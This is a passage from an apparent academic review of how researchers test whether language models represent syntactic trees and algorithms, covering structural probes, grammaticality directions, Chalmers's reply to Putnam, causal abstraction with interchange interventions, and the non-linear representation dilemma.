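A probe's average score doesn't always show which links it finds. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained probes on the states in layer 16 of three models (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large) and tested them on ordinary text and on 80,000 artificial sentences. The probes found far more of the correct links than simple baselines did, but they were biased towards linking words that are close together. When three words separated the subject from the verb, as in *The mouse quickly and silently moves*, accuracy on that link fell by about 40 percentage points. A noun next to the verb could also mislead the probes, as in *The mouse by the cat moves*. They were also less accurate on deeply nested structures, and for words ten levels down the tree they did no better than the same algorithm applied to the raw states, without B.

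A word's predictability made little difference, which counts against the suspicion that the probes detect only pairs of words that often occur together.

In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored a probe separately on each of 42 dependency relations. The probe did very well on the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, as in *was liked*, and very badly on the link between the two clauses in *the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven*, although the two relations are about equally common in the test text. Three factors accounted for about 74% of the differences in score between relations: the average distance between the two words, how much that distance varies, and how varied the heads are in meaning. The probe did worse on relations with more varied heads, but the variety of the dependents had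 no clear effect. The pattern was similar in five models.

Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of varied heads as a limit on how abstract the models' syntax is. A grammar's rule for direct objects applies equally to "eat", "own" and "resemble", so a system with a fully abstract version of this rule shouldn't do worse on some verbs than on others. But the limit could also lie in the probe, which uses a single linear map for all 42 relations. If a model encodes objects slightly differently for different verbs, a single map will miss some objects even if the model always distinguishes them from subjects. Vigneaux and colleagues note that nobody has yet proved that the models use the encoding the probes detect.

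The same caution applies to studies of the order in which parts of a tree emerge. Someya, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational Probing*, trained probes on successive layers of BERT, a model that reads a whole sentence at once. For each part of the tree, they computed an *expected layer*, the average layer number, weighted by how much the probe's score improved at each layer. If half the improvement comes at layer 2 and half at layer 6, the expected layer is 4. In *The concert caused a major stir*, the links inside "a major stir" emerged in lower layers than the links between "caused" and its subject and object. The order was the same in all four sentence types and both sizes of BERT they tested.

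Someya and colleagues conclude that BERT derives trees from the bottom up. Each layer's activations cause the next layer's, so "derivation" has a more literal meaning here than in Chomsky's grammar, whose steps have no order in time. But links inside a phrase tend to be shorter than those between a verb and its object, and Vigneaux and colleagues found that longer links generally become recoverable in deeper layers. Distance could therefore explain part of the bottom-up order. Showing that a higher layer builds the clause out of phrases from lower layers would require disturbing the representations of the phrases and checking whether the representation of the clause changes.

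### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If models use the trees that probes find, one might expect models with better probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as *These dogs like to jump* and *These dogs likes to jump*. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one.

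Across the whole benchmark, the structural probe's scores accounted for about 5% of the differences between models, which was not statistically significant. Two other syntactic probes did no better. Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena showed a significant correlation, the agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to.

Even this correlation may be an accident. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict how close two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. They compared only words of the same part of speech, to keep syntax out of the task. This probe's scores nevertheless correlated with how well models handled irregular word forms. (Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which test whether a probe is memorizing, this one tests whether a correlation with behaviour has anything to do with syntax.)

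They then checked, for hard cases of subject–verb agreement, whether the probe had linked the subject to the verb and whether the model had preferred the right sentence. In three of the four sets they examined, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, roughly as often as two coin tosses would.

These results count strongly against inferring use from a probe score. They are weaker evidence that models don't use syntactic structure, because a model might encode the link between subject and verb in a form that the probe misses. It might also choose the right verb without using the whole tree. In *These dogs like*, for example, adjacent words are enough to choose the verb. Finally, a probe score measures how easily a linear map can recover a tree, and a model could make use of a tree that is harder to recover.

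*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B both improved on BLiMP after the researchers added a component that feeds parse trees into the models. Probes also recovered more of the trees from the models' lower and upper layers. But the added component could have caused each improvement independently of the other.

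### Grammaticality as a direction

Other researchers have probed for whether a sentence is grammatical, which is simpler than recovering its tree. A language model's probabilities are a poor guide to this, because a sentence can be improbable merely for being long or describing something odd. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a direction in state space that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

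Their probe needs almost no training. Its direction is the average state for grammatical sentences minus the average state for ungrammatical ones. If these averages are (0.5, 0.1) and (−0.5, −0.1), the direction is (1, 0.2). For a new sentence with state (0.3, −0.4), multiplying matching components of the state and the direction and adding the products gives 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22. The result is positive, so the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical.

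Li and Kim built a control probe from the same sentences with shuffled labels, and counted a real probe as successful only if its accuracy exceeded the control's by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. They found a clear separation that other properties of the sentences, such as plausibility, couldn't fully explain. A direction computed from one kind of grammatical error often worked for other kinds and, to some degree, for other languages.

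Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and inserted, deleted or shuffled a few words in each. They then trained a linear probe to tell the damaged sentences from the originals. On sentences that linguists had judged, the probe also separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones, and did so better than the model's own probabilities. It was worse than the probabilities at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, which is desirable in a measure of grammar.

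The English probe transferred to Swedish. With Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored a random acceptable Swedish sentence higher than a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for the model's probabilities. But the probabilities did slightly better than the probe on matched pairs of Dutch sentences.

These probes show that the states encode, in a simple form, whether a sentence is grammatical. They cannot show which grammar, if any, the network has, because even a direction that tracked grammaticality perfectly would fit every grammar that generates the same sentences. Trees contain more information than grammaticality judgements, so probing for trees might seem a better way to identify the grammar.

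### Rival grammars

Linguists also disagree about trees. In a dependency tree for "dogs chase cats", "chase" is as close to "dogs" as to "cats". A phrase-structure tree groups the sentence as [dogs [chase cats]], which puts the verb closer to its object. If we count edges through the phrase nodes, "chase" and "cats" are 2 apart, and "dogs" is 3 from each.

The three states from the earlier example fit this tree too. A new map B′ turns the first two components of a difference between states, *a* and *b*, into the list (*a* + *b*, *b*, *a*, *a*). For "dogs" and "chase", *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives (1, 0, 1, 1) and a squared length of 3. The squared length is 2 for "chase" and "cats", and 3 for "dogs" and "cats". Both maps are linear, so the same nine activations yield a dependency tree under B and the distances of a phrase-structure tree under B′.

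A probe has to use the same map for thousands of sentences, which is harder than fitting one short sentence, but probes for both kinds of tree succeed at that scale. Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, notes that David Arps and colleagues largely recovered simplified phrase-structure trees in 2022. Programs can automatically convert the phrase-structure trees of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated text, into dependency trees, so states that carry enough information for one kind of tree will often carry enough for the other.

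A sentence's dependency tree and phrase-structure tree have different numbers of nodes, so the network's state can't be identical with both. A better probe score for one grammar wouldn't establish that the state is identical with that grammar's tree, because the score might only reflect the design of the probe. A structural probe assigns one point to each word, which suits dependency trees, but phrase-structure trees also have nodes that don't correspond to any single word.

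Kennedy looked for cases where the grammars make different predictions. *They seemed to annoy him* and *They wanted to annoy him* have identical dependency trees, with "they" two edges from "annoy". Generative grammars in Chomsky's tradition assign them different trees, because "want" takes a larger clause than "seem", with an extra layer above "to". Kennedy trained structural probes only on dependency trees, then measured distances in 33,120 such sentences in eight models. If the models' states reflected only the dependency tree, the distances should be the same for both verbs.

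The average distance from "they" to "annoy" was larger with verbs like "want" (2.04) than with verbs like "seem" (1.82), as the generative trees predict. Between "annoy" and "him", where those trees don't differ, it was 1.50 for both. However, the extra layer should also increase the distance between "they" and "to", and only two of the eight models individually showed a significant difference there. The verbs also differ in meaning, because "wanted" describes something about them, while "seemed" only qualifies the claim that they annoyed him. Kennedy accepts that this difference, which generative grammar also recognizes, could explain the results.

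Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, applied the same strategy to 13 newer models. They compared three questions:

1. *What did she see him eat?*
2. *What did she expect him to eat?*
3. *What did she think he ate?*

Chen and Chin measured the distance between the embedded subject ("him" or "he") and its verb, which they treat as one dependency edge apart in all three questions. In every model and at most layers, the distance was longest in the second question and shortest in the third. They explain this using *phases*, stretches of a sentence that the grammar closes off once they are complete. In their analysis, a phase boundary separates the subject and verb in the second and third questions, but in the third, another phase contains both and brings them closer together. When they replaced the main verb's state with that of a verb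 from another type of question, the distances in 8 of the 13 models shifted as this analysis predicts, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to the wording alone.

The pattern is robust, but the explanation is less secure. Phase theory describes what a grammar can do at each step of a derivation and makes no predictions about distances between vectors. Chen and Chin therefore had to assume that words in the same phase end up closer together, and that in the third question this effect is stronger than the effect of the boundary. They present their explanation as one possibility.

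The dependency tree may also vary more than the design allows. On one common analysis, which Chen and Chin mention, "him" depends on "expect" rather than "eat". If the treebank used to train the probe treats "see him eat" and "expect him to eat" this way, "him" is two edges from "eat", while "he" is only one edge from "ate". The dependency tree would then predict the shorter distance in the third question, and the extra word "to" could account for the longer one in the second. Chen and Chin checked the distances with an automatic parser that uses a different annotation scheme, which they consider equivalent for these links.

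Even without this problem, evidence that distances depart from one grammar does not by itself support a particular rival. Any grammar that separates the three kinds of clause could explain the results, given a suitable assumption about how its structure affects distances. The psychologists who timed transformations faced the same difficulty.

### Several vehicles and several formats

The search for the one grammar that matches a model's states may wrongly assume that there is only one. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory distinguishes the *vehicles* of representation, the things in a network that carry content, from their *format*, how those vehicles are structured. He argues that a network can have several of each, as a natural language has both words that refer to objects and sentences that can be true or false. The weights may carry some contents and the activations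 others.

Mallory proposes that a transformer represents some contents by directions in state space and others by distances between states. Some token numbers work only as names. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the number 359 stands for "un", but the fact that 359 is smaller than 66291 corresponds to nothing about "un". Other vehicles have an *analogue* format, in which relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things they represent. On this view, one network could have both a direction for grammaticality and distances that match a dependency tree. It could also carry information about phrases in some other way.

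Although structure can be represented in several formats, not every pattern a probe finds is a representation of structure. Mallory uses the term *structural representation* only when the network's operations use the relations between vehicles (the states that carry content). If distances between states mirror distances in a tree but nothing in the network uses those distances, the states have an analogue structure without structurally representing the tree.

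Transformers do have operations that respond to relations between states. Their *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, compare states in pairs by computing a weighted product of their components. Such a product is closely related to the distance that a structural probe measures, because

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² = ‖Bh_i‖² + ‖Bh_j‖² − 2(Bh_i)·(Bh_j)

and the last term is a weighted product of the two states. A head whose weights matched B in the right way would therefore be sensitive to part of what determines the tree distances. But researchers choose B to fit a treebank, without looking at the heads, and the heads might compare words in entirely different ways.

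## Realization defined by interventions: causal abstraction, 2020 to 2026

A probe maps a network's states to symbols but doesn't test that mapping against the states' causes and effects. Philosophers of mind had learned decades earlier that a mapping without such a test is worth very little, because some mapping exists between almost any physical system and almost any computation.

### The rock and the automaton

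In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system realizes every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, restates the argument with a rock and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the automaton changes state once a minute, so it goes through ABABABA. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it slightly. We can therefore call its conditions during the first minute s1, those during the second minute s2, and so on up to s7. We let A correspond to "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B to "s2, s4 or s6". Under this mapping the rock also goes through ABABABA, and the same method works for any other automaton that takes no input.

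Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* presents the argument as a threat to the view that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind, since rocks would have that structure too. The argument also threatens the realizational reading, because if a state realized a parse tree whenever some mapping existed between them, every state would realize every tree.

Chalmers replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. A system runs a program only if it *would* also have gone through the right states in other circumstances. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have been in a condition that the mapping doesn't cover. An automaton can also have rules, such as "C leads to D", for states that never come up in a given run, and nothing about the rock corresponds to those rules.

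Chalmers went on to show that this requirement is easier to meet than it looks. Suppose the rock contains a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and the dial is a part that stays in whatever position someone puts it. The clock makes the transitions reliable. Each position of the dial starts a new sequence, which we can map to automaton states that haven't come up yet. Automata that take inputs are harder to realize, but a system that also records its inputs can do it, as long as it produces the right outputs. For example, suppose a device outputs 0 for every number it receives. If it had a dial and a record of its inputs, it would count as running a program that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way.

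Chalmers attributed the problem to the automata's states, which have no parts. He proposed using automata whose states are lists of components, each with its own rule. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must be able to vary independently. Very few physical systems would meet this condition for a complex program. Davies's mirror condition is a similar requirement for speakers.

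(Tim Maudlin had raised a worry about this kind of reply in 1989. If someone blocks a connection that a system isn't using at the moment, the system no longer satisfies some of the "would have" conditions, but it is hard to believe that its conscious experience changes. This is a problem for computational theories of consciousness more than for claims about which program a system runs.)

### Translating interventions

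*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes the causal requirement precise, starting from *causal models*. A causal model consists of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model with one variable for each unit, and most programs and circuits are easy to describe as causal models too. An *intervention* replaces one or more mechanisms, for example by holding a variable at 1 regardless of the values of the variables it normally depends on.

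Let L be a low-level model, such as a network, and H a high-level model, such as an algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every low-level intervention *i* that has a high-level counterpart. On the left, L_i is the network after the intervention, and Run(L_i) is the complete list of values that its variables take when it runs. The function τ translates this list into values for the algorithm's variables. On the right, ω translates the intervention itself, so H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching intervention. A researcher can therefore intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and must get the same values both ways. Neither τ nor ω has to cover everything that could happen in the network, but between them they must reach every setting of the algorithm's variables and every intervention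 on the algorithm.

Choosing an input counts as an intervention because it fixes the input variables. If researchers intervened only on inputs, the equation would require only that the algorithm's variables can be read off the network's states, which is roughly what a probe tests. Interventions on internal units also test what effects those states have.

The usual test is an *interchange intervention*, which researchers began to use on neural networks in 2020. They run the network on one input, the *source*, and record the activations of a group of units. Then they run it on another input, the *base*, and replace the same units' activations with the recorded ones. If those units realize a variable of the algorithm, the network's output should match the algorithm's output on the base input with that variable set to the value it has on the source input.

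### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task from the psychology of animals and children. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists use the task to test abstract thought because it requires comparing two relations. Chimpanzees and two-year-olds can do it with some help from symbols, but pigeons have not managed it.

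One algorithm for the task is a small circuit with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ compares A₃ and A₄ in the same way, and the output C compares B₁ and B₂.

Geiger and colleagues describe a network of thirteen units that realizes this circuit. It has four inputs (x₁ to x₄), two layers of four units and one output. Each unit after the inputs computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with 0. Before that replacement, the sums in the first layer are

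x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄, x₄ − x₃

If h₁ to h₄ are the resulting activations, the sums in the second layer are

(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄), (h₃ + h₄) − (h₁ + h₂), h₁ + h₂, h₃ + h₄

The output unit adds the first two activations of the second layer and subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two.

To read the circuit's variables off the network, we set B₁ to 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise, and do the same for B₂ with h₃ and h₄. C is 1 if the network's output is 0, and 0 if the output is positive. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second layer.

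| Run | Input | First layer | Second layer | Output | B₁, B₂, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Source | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Interchange | 1, 1, 0, 1 | **1, 0**, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the base input only the first pair matches. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so C is 0, which is correct because the pairs are not alike. In the source input neither pair matches. The output unit's sum is −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98, which becomes 0, so C is 1. Adding these two terms instead of subtracting them would give 1.98 and the wrong answer. This network is based on a larger one that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) built for pairs of shapes in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The larger network has the same two subtractions.

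The last row is an interchange that keeps the base input but takes the first two activations of the first layer, in bold, from the source. The matching intervention in the circuit changes B₁ from 1 to 0 and leaves B₂ at 0, which changes C from 0 to 1. The network's output changes in the same way. With inputs of 0 and 1, each half of the first layer can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so an interchange can produce nine combinations. The network's output matches the circuit's for all nine.

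The same network shows why a good probe score doesn't establish that a unit realizes a variable. The third unit of the second layer is 0 when the first pair matches and 1 when it doesn't, so a probe could read B₁ from it without error. Suppose we run the network on (1, 0, 1, 0) and overwrite this unit with its value for (1, 1, 0, 1), which is 0. If the unit realized B₁, this would set B₁ to 1 while B₂ stayed at 0, and C would become 0. But the output unit's sum is now −0.99, so the output is still 0 and C is still 1. The unit therefore doesn't have B₁'s causal role in the computation, even though it encodes B₁'s value.

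The equation holds only for states that some input can produce. If we set h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which no input does, they are equal, so B₁ should be 1. With h₃ and h₄ at 0, the circuit classifies the pairs as alike, but the network outputs 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means they aren't. Interchanges avoid this problem here because each half of the first layer always comes from a real input.

### Rotating the axes

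A trained network rarely has such tidy groups of units. When Geiger and other collaborators trained a network on the same kind of task, they could not find separate groups of units for B₁ and B₂, but they did find the variables after rotating the space of activations.

*Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates this with two units that encode two inputs along axes tilted by 20 degrees. For the inputs (1, 0) the units hold about (0.94, −0.34), and for (0, 1) they hold about (0.34, 0.94). Each unit mixes the two inputs, so overwriting either unit would disturb both inputs. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees gives each input its own coordinate. A researcher can then swap one coordinate, reverse the rotation and let the network continue.

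In *distributed alignment search*, the researcher chooses how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each variable, and training adjusts the rotation so that interchanges produce the algorithm's outputs as often as possible. The score, called *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the proportion of interchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. A high score on new cases counts as evidence that the network realizes the algorithm.

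### One circuit, two algorithms

Geiger and colleagues' general definition allows any reversible translation of a system's variables, not just a rotation. They show what this permits with a second circuit that solves the same task. Its variable D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches. D₂ computes the whole answer from the four inputs in one step, and the output C copies D₂, so nothing depends on D₁.

The translation sets B₁ equal to D₁, and sets B₂ to 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0, as in the first circuit. This works for every input, because if you know whether the first pair matches and whether the pairs are alike, you can work out whether the second pair matches.

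Interventions are harder to translate. In the first circuit, setting B₁ to 0 on this input changes the output from 0 to 1. In the second, setting D₁ to 0 doesn't change the output. But an intervention can replace several mechanisms at once, so the translated intervention sets D₁ to 0 and also rewires D₂ to depend only on the second pair, making it 1 if that pair doesn't match. The output then changes to 1, as in the first circuit. Every intervention on the first circuit has a counterpart of this kind, and changing B₁ in this way doesn't affect B₂.

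By this definition, the second circuit supports two algorithms. As it stands, it computes the answer in one step, and under the translation it compares each pair separately and then compares the results. Most people would say it only does the first. If a child solved the task this way, we would hardly say the child succeeded by checking whether each pair matched and then comparing the results. The second comparison takes place in the instructions for rewiring D₂ rather than in the circuit.

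Geiger and colleagues take this objection seriously but are inclined to accept the definition anyway. Anyone who knows the translation can completely control the circuit in the first algorithm's terms, and on their account, a causal explanation should provide control and correct answers to "what if" questions. They conclude that some true claims about implementation explain very little.

### Any algorithm in almost any network

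Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. An *alignment map* converts the activations of a layer into new coordinates from which one can read the algorithm's variables, as the rotation does. If researchers may use any reversible map, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

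1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different states.
3. Every layer has, for each possible output, some state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and at least one to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these conditions are reasonable. They prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

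The binary cash register shows roughly how such a map can work. Suppose the register is adding 7 and 5 and still has a record of both prices. Its state then determines what the decimal procedure would carry, so the map can include a coordinate for the decimal carry, which here is 1. Setting the carry to 0 is mapped to a binary state that leads to a total of 2, the answer someone would get with the school procedure if they forgot to carry. Every intervention on the decimal procedure now has the right effect on the register, even though nothing in the register ever carries a decimal 1 and all the decimal arithmetic is in the map.

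The theorem shows only that such maps exist, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some. They trained a three-layer network to compare pairs of vectors, then tested a map that left the units as they were, linear maps (rotations or reflections), and maps computed by a reversible neural network, which can bend the space as well as turn it. With the linear maps, they found the variable or variables for whether the pairs matched in the earlier layers, but the results were much worse in the third. With the reversible network, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer holds these variables, but the non-linear results would have contradicted this.

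They then applied the method to untrained networks with random weights. In the first layer of such a network, the most complex maps still matched the algorithm with two equality variables on more than 80% of interchanges.

The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences such as *Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to*, where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, but only those with 160 million or more learn the task. With a non-linear map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size. Untrained models cannot complete the sentences, so the accuracy must come largely from the map, which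 had learned to do the task while it was learning to find the variable.

Geiger and colleagues read these experiments more optimistically, writing that the maps were strikingly difficult to find and that even reversible networks with several layers couldn't learn them. That description is accurate for one of the three algorithms for comparing pairs, which copies the first object before computing the answer. No map raised that algorithm's accuracy much above 50%, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small. But for the other two algorithms, and for the sentences about Juana and Kristi, the maps were quite learnable.

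### Which maps to allow

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. A unit in a network starts by computing a weighted sum of other activations, so later units can easily use information that a linear map can isolate. Linear maps have also been enough to find variables for arithmetic, board games and syntax in many studies of language models. Their accuracy can also reflect what a model has learned. The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues used begins to do the sentence task after about 3,000 training steps, and the accuracy of linear maps rises roughly along with the model's performance. An eight-layer non-linear map is nearly perfect from the start, so its accuracy does not show what the model has learned.

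Sutter and colleagues admit that this makes the linear restriction look right, but say they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can itself learn some of the task. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity either.

Restricting the maps to linear ones could also rule out variables that a network uses. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. Some of these networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a length. If a symbol occurred twice, both copies lay along the same line at different scales, so no rotation could give each position its own coordinate. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model. Sutter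 and colleagues count the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers as evidence of non-linear encoding, but this depends on what "linear" means, because a helix can lie in a linear subspace of several dimensions. The restriction to linear maps is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about how networks store information. It may well be true of most variables in language models, but results from a method that assumes it can't be evidence for it.

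Another remedy is to penalize complicated maps. But researchers who use probes have never agreed on how to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Sutter and colleagues expect the same difficulty here, which is the dilemma in their title. Comparing the trained network with an untrained copy helps somewhat. If the same kind of map can align the algorithm with both networks, its success in the trained one is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. But some information is easy to extract even from random networks, so a good score in the untrained copy does not prove that the trained network lacks the variable.

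Philosophers have suggested restricting maps to "natural" states, or requiring independent grounds for saying what a state represents. Chalmers had already doubted the first idea in 1996, because he saw no adequate objective way to separate natural from unnatural states. Geiger and colleagues add that either restriction would have to rest on something other than the control that interventions provide.

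They prefer to ask whether the map still works for new inputs. Suppose a child compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces correctly. If the child uses the first circuit, which judges each pair separately, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, because only the values of the input variables change. A translation devised only for shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this. Jing Huang and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2025. Variables they had located with linear maps helped them predict whether a model would also solve variants of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

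This restriction rules out the suspicious maps for the sentence task. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The maps with perfect scores had also been tested on new sentences, but those sentences used names from training. Testing generalization therefore rules out bad maps only if the new inputs differ from the old ones in the right way, and researchers have to decide which differences count. A map that fails on new names can't be used to predict how a model will handle them, but it might still correctly describe what the model does with the old ones.

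Of these restrictions, generalization has the best justification, because people usually want to know what algorithm a network uses in order to predict what it will do next. But this only justifies preferring some explanations to others. Geiger and colleagues accept that and leave the definition of implementation unrestricted. Their position won't satisfy someone who thinks that the binary register plainly *doesn't* carry in decimal, whatever anyone wants to predict.

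### Variables that are partly symbols

Even with a sensible choice of maps, a network may fit an algorithm only to some degree. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks and transformers on sequences in which the correct next token depends on a number that no token represents. For example, a network might have to produce as many tokens of one kind as it has just seen of another. A programmer would solve this with a counter, a variable that goes up by 1 for each token seen and then down by 1 for each token produced.

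Grant and colleagues found that the match with such algorithms could be very close, only approximate, or absent, depending on the type of network, its size and the task. In the recurrent networks, they found number variables that were "graded" and "symbol-like". Researchers can locate and intervene on these variables as they would with a program's variables, but their values vary by degrees, whereas a program's counter holds an exact whole number, such as 3 or 4.

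Some of the failures came from the choice of map. Distributed alignment search had used only maps that preserve lengths and angles, and Grant and colleagues extended it to other linear maps. For example, if two units hold *p* + *q* and *q*, where *p* and *q* are the variables of interest, changing *p* and changing *q* move the state in directions that are not at right angles, so no rotation gives each variable its own coordinate. Subtracting the second activation from the first recovers *p*, and the second unit already holds *q*. The extension is modest because the maps must still be linear, but it changes which networks count as having a number variable.

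Other failures came from a real difference in the algorithm. Grant and colleagues prove that transformers with too few attention layers cannot solve these tasks by updating a running state, and must work from the earlier tokens each time. Similarly, one cashier might keep a running total while another adds up the whole receipt again after each item. Both announce the same totals, but if someone changes the first cashier's running total, every later total will be wrong, whereas the second cashier has no running total to change. Interventions on a network can detect the same kind of difference.

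Grant and colleagues see no reason to expect a network to match an algorithm exactly, since networks learn gradually from examples and nobody gives them an algorithm to follow. They still recommend making the comparison because it helps people understand, predict and control what networks do.

The theory can accommodate inexact matches by measuring the average error. *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of approximating ordinary addition with a model that can only add multiples of 10. For 347 + 415, rounding both numbers down first gives 340 + 410 = 750, while rounding down the true total of 762 gives 760. The results differ by 10 whenever the units column produces a carry. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, so the average error is 4.5, and whoever uses the model decides whether that is close enough.

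Many philosophers hold that a state represents something only if it could *mis*represent it. Tolerating some error in the match between a network and an algorithm allows for this possibility. Suppose a network for comparing pairs wrongly treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. The network perfectly realizes an algorithm with that exception built in, and by that algorithm its answer is correct. Geiger and colleagues point out that we can call the answer a mistake only if we prefer a simpler algorithm, without the exception, to the one that describes the network more accurately. They suggest reasons for this preference, such as that the simpler algorithm may predict more, or that the larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it.

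### Realization relative to a map

Causal abstraction makes the realizational reading precise. Activations realize the carry if and only if replacing them with the activations from another sum changes the output exactly as changing the carry would. This definition does not support the identity reading, because two different states of the network that compares pairs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both realize B₁ = 0.

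The definition does not specify which maps are allowed, which inputs are covered or how much error is tolerated. The choice of maps matters most for the difference between the realizational and indirect realizational readings. The decimal procedure was supposed to *characterize* the binary register without being realized in it. But if any map is allowed, the register does realize the decimal procedure, provided it keeps enough information about the prices, and the two readings no longer differ. Restricting the maps can restore the difference, but where the line falls then depends on the restriction.

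Two researchers can therefore agree on the result of every experiment on a language model and still disagree about whether it realizes a certain grammar, because only one of them allows nonlinear maps. They can make their claims comparable by stating the maps, inputs and accuracy along with the grammar. For example, others could check the claim that "these states realize the tree under a linear map, for sentences of up to twenty words, in 95% of interchanges", which leaves open how the model handles longer sentences.

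## Symbolic structures built into and found in transformers, 2025 and 2026

Researchers who test whether a trained network implements an algorithm have to choose a map between the two, and the result depends on their choice. Building a network from an algorithm avoids this problem because the design already pairs activations with symbols. Smolensky has worked on both kinds of network, translating a symbolic program into a transformer and searching for tensor products in networks that learned from examples.

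### A program turned into a transformer

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) programmed a transformer to continue a pattern after a single example. In the prompts, Q marks the start of a question and A the start of an answer. A prompt might begin with the question *Q B C V D E* and its answer, *A D E V B C*, which swaps the letters before V with the letters after it. If the prompt then ends with *Q F G V J K L A*, the network should make the same swap and produce *J K L V F G*. The letters have no meaning, so knowledge of English can't help.

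The network can be described at four levels, adapted from Marr's. The highest specifies which continuation goes with which prompt. Below it are two algorithmic levels, each with its own programming language, and at the bottom are the network's numerical weights. One compiler translates the upper algorithm into the lower one, and another translates the lower algorithm into weights.

The upper algorithm is a *production system*, a list of if–then rules that read and write variables. Cognitive scientists have long used such systems to model human thinking. Every position in the string has a cell with variables for its symbol, its region (such as the new question), its field (which slot of the pattern it belongs to) and its index (0 for the first symbol in a field, 1 for later ones). Other variables hold the symbol and field of the previous cell. The first rules compute these values for the prompt,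 and later rules generate the answer.

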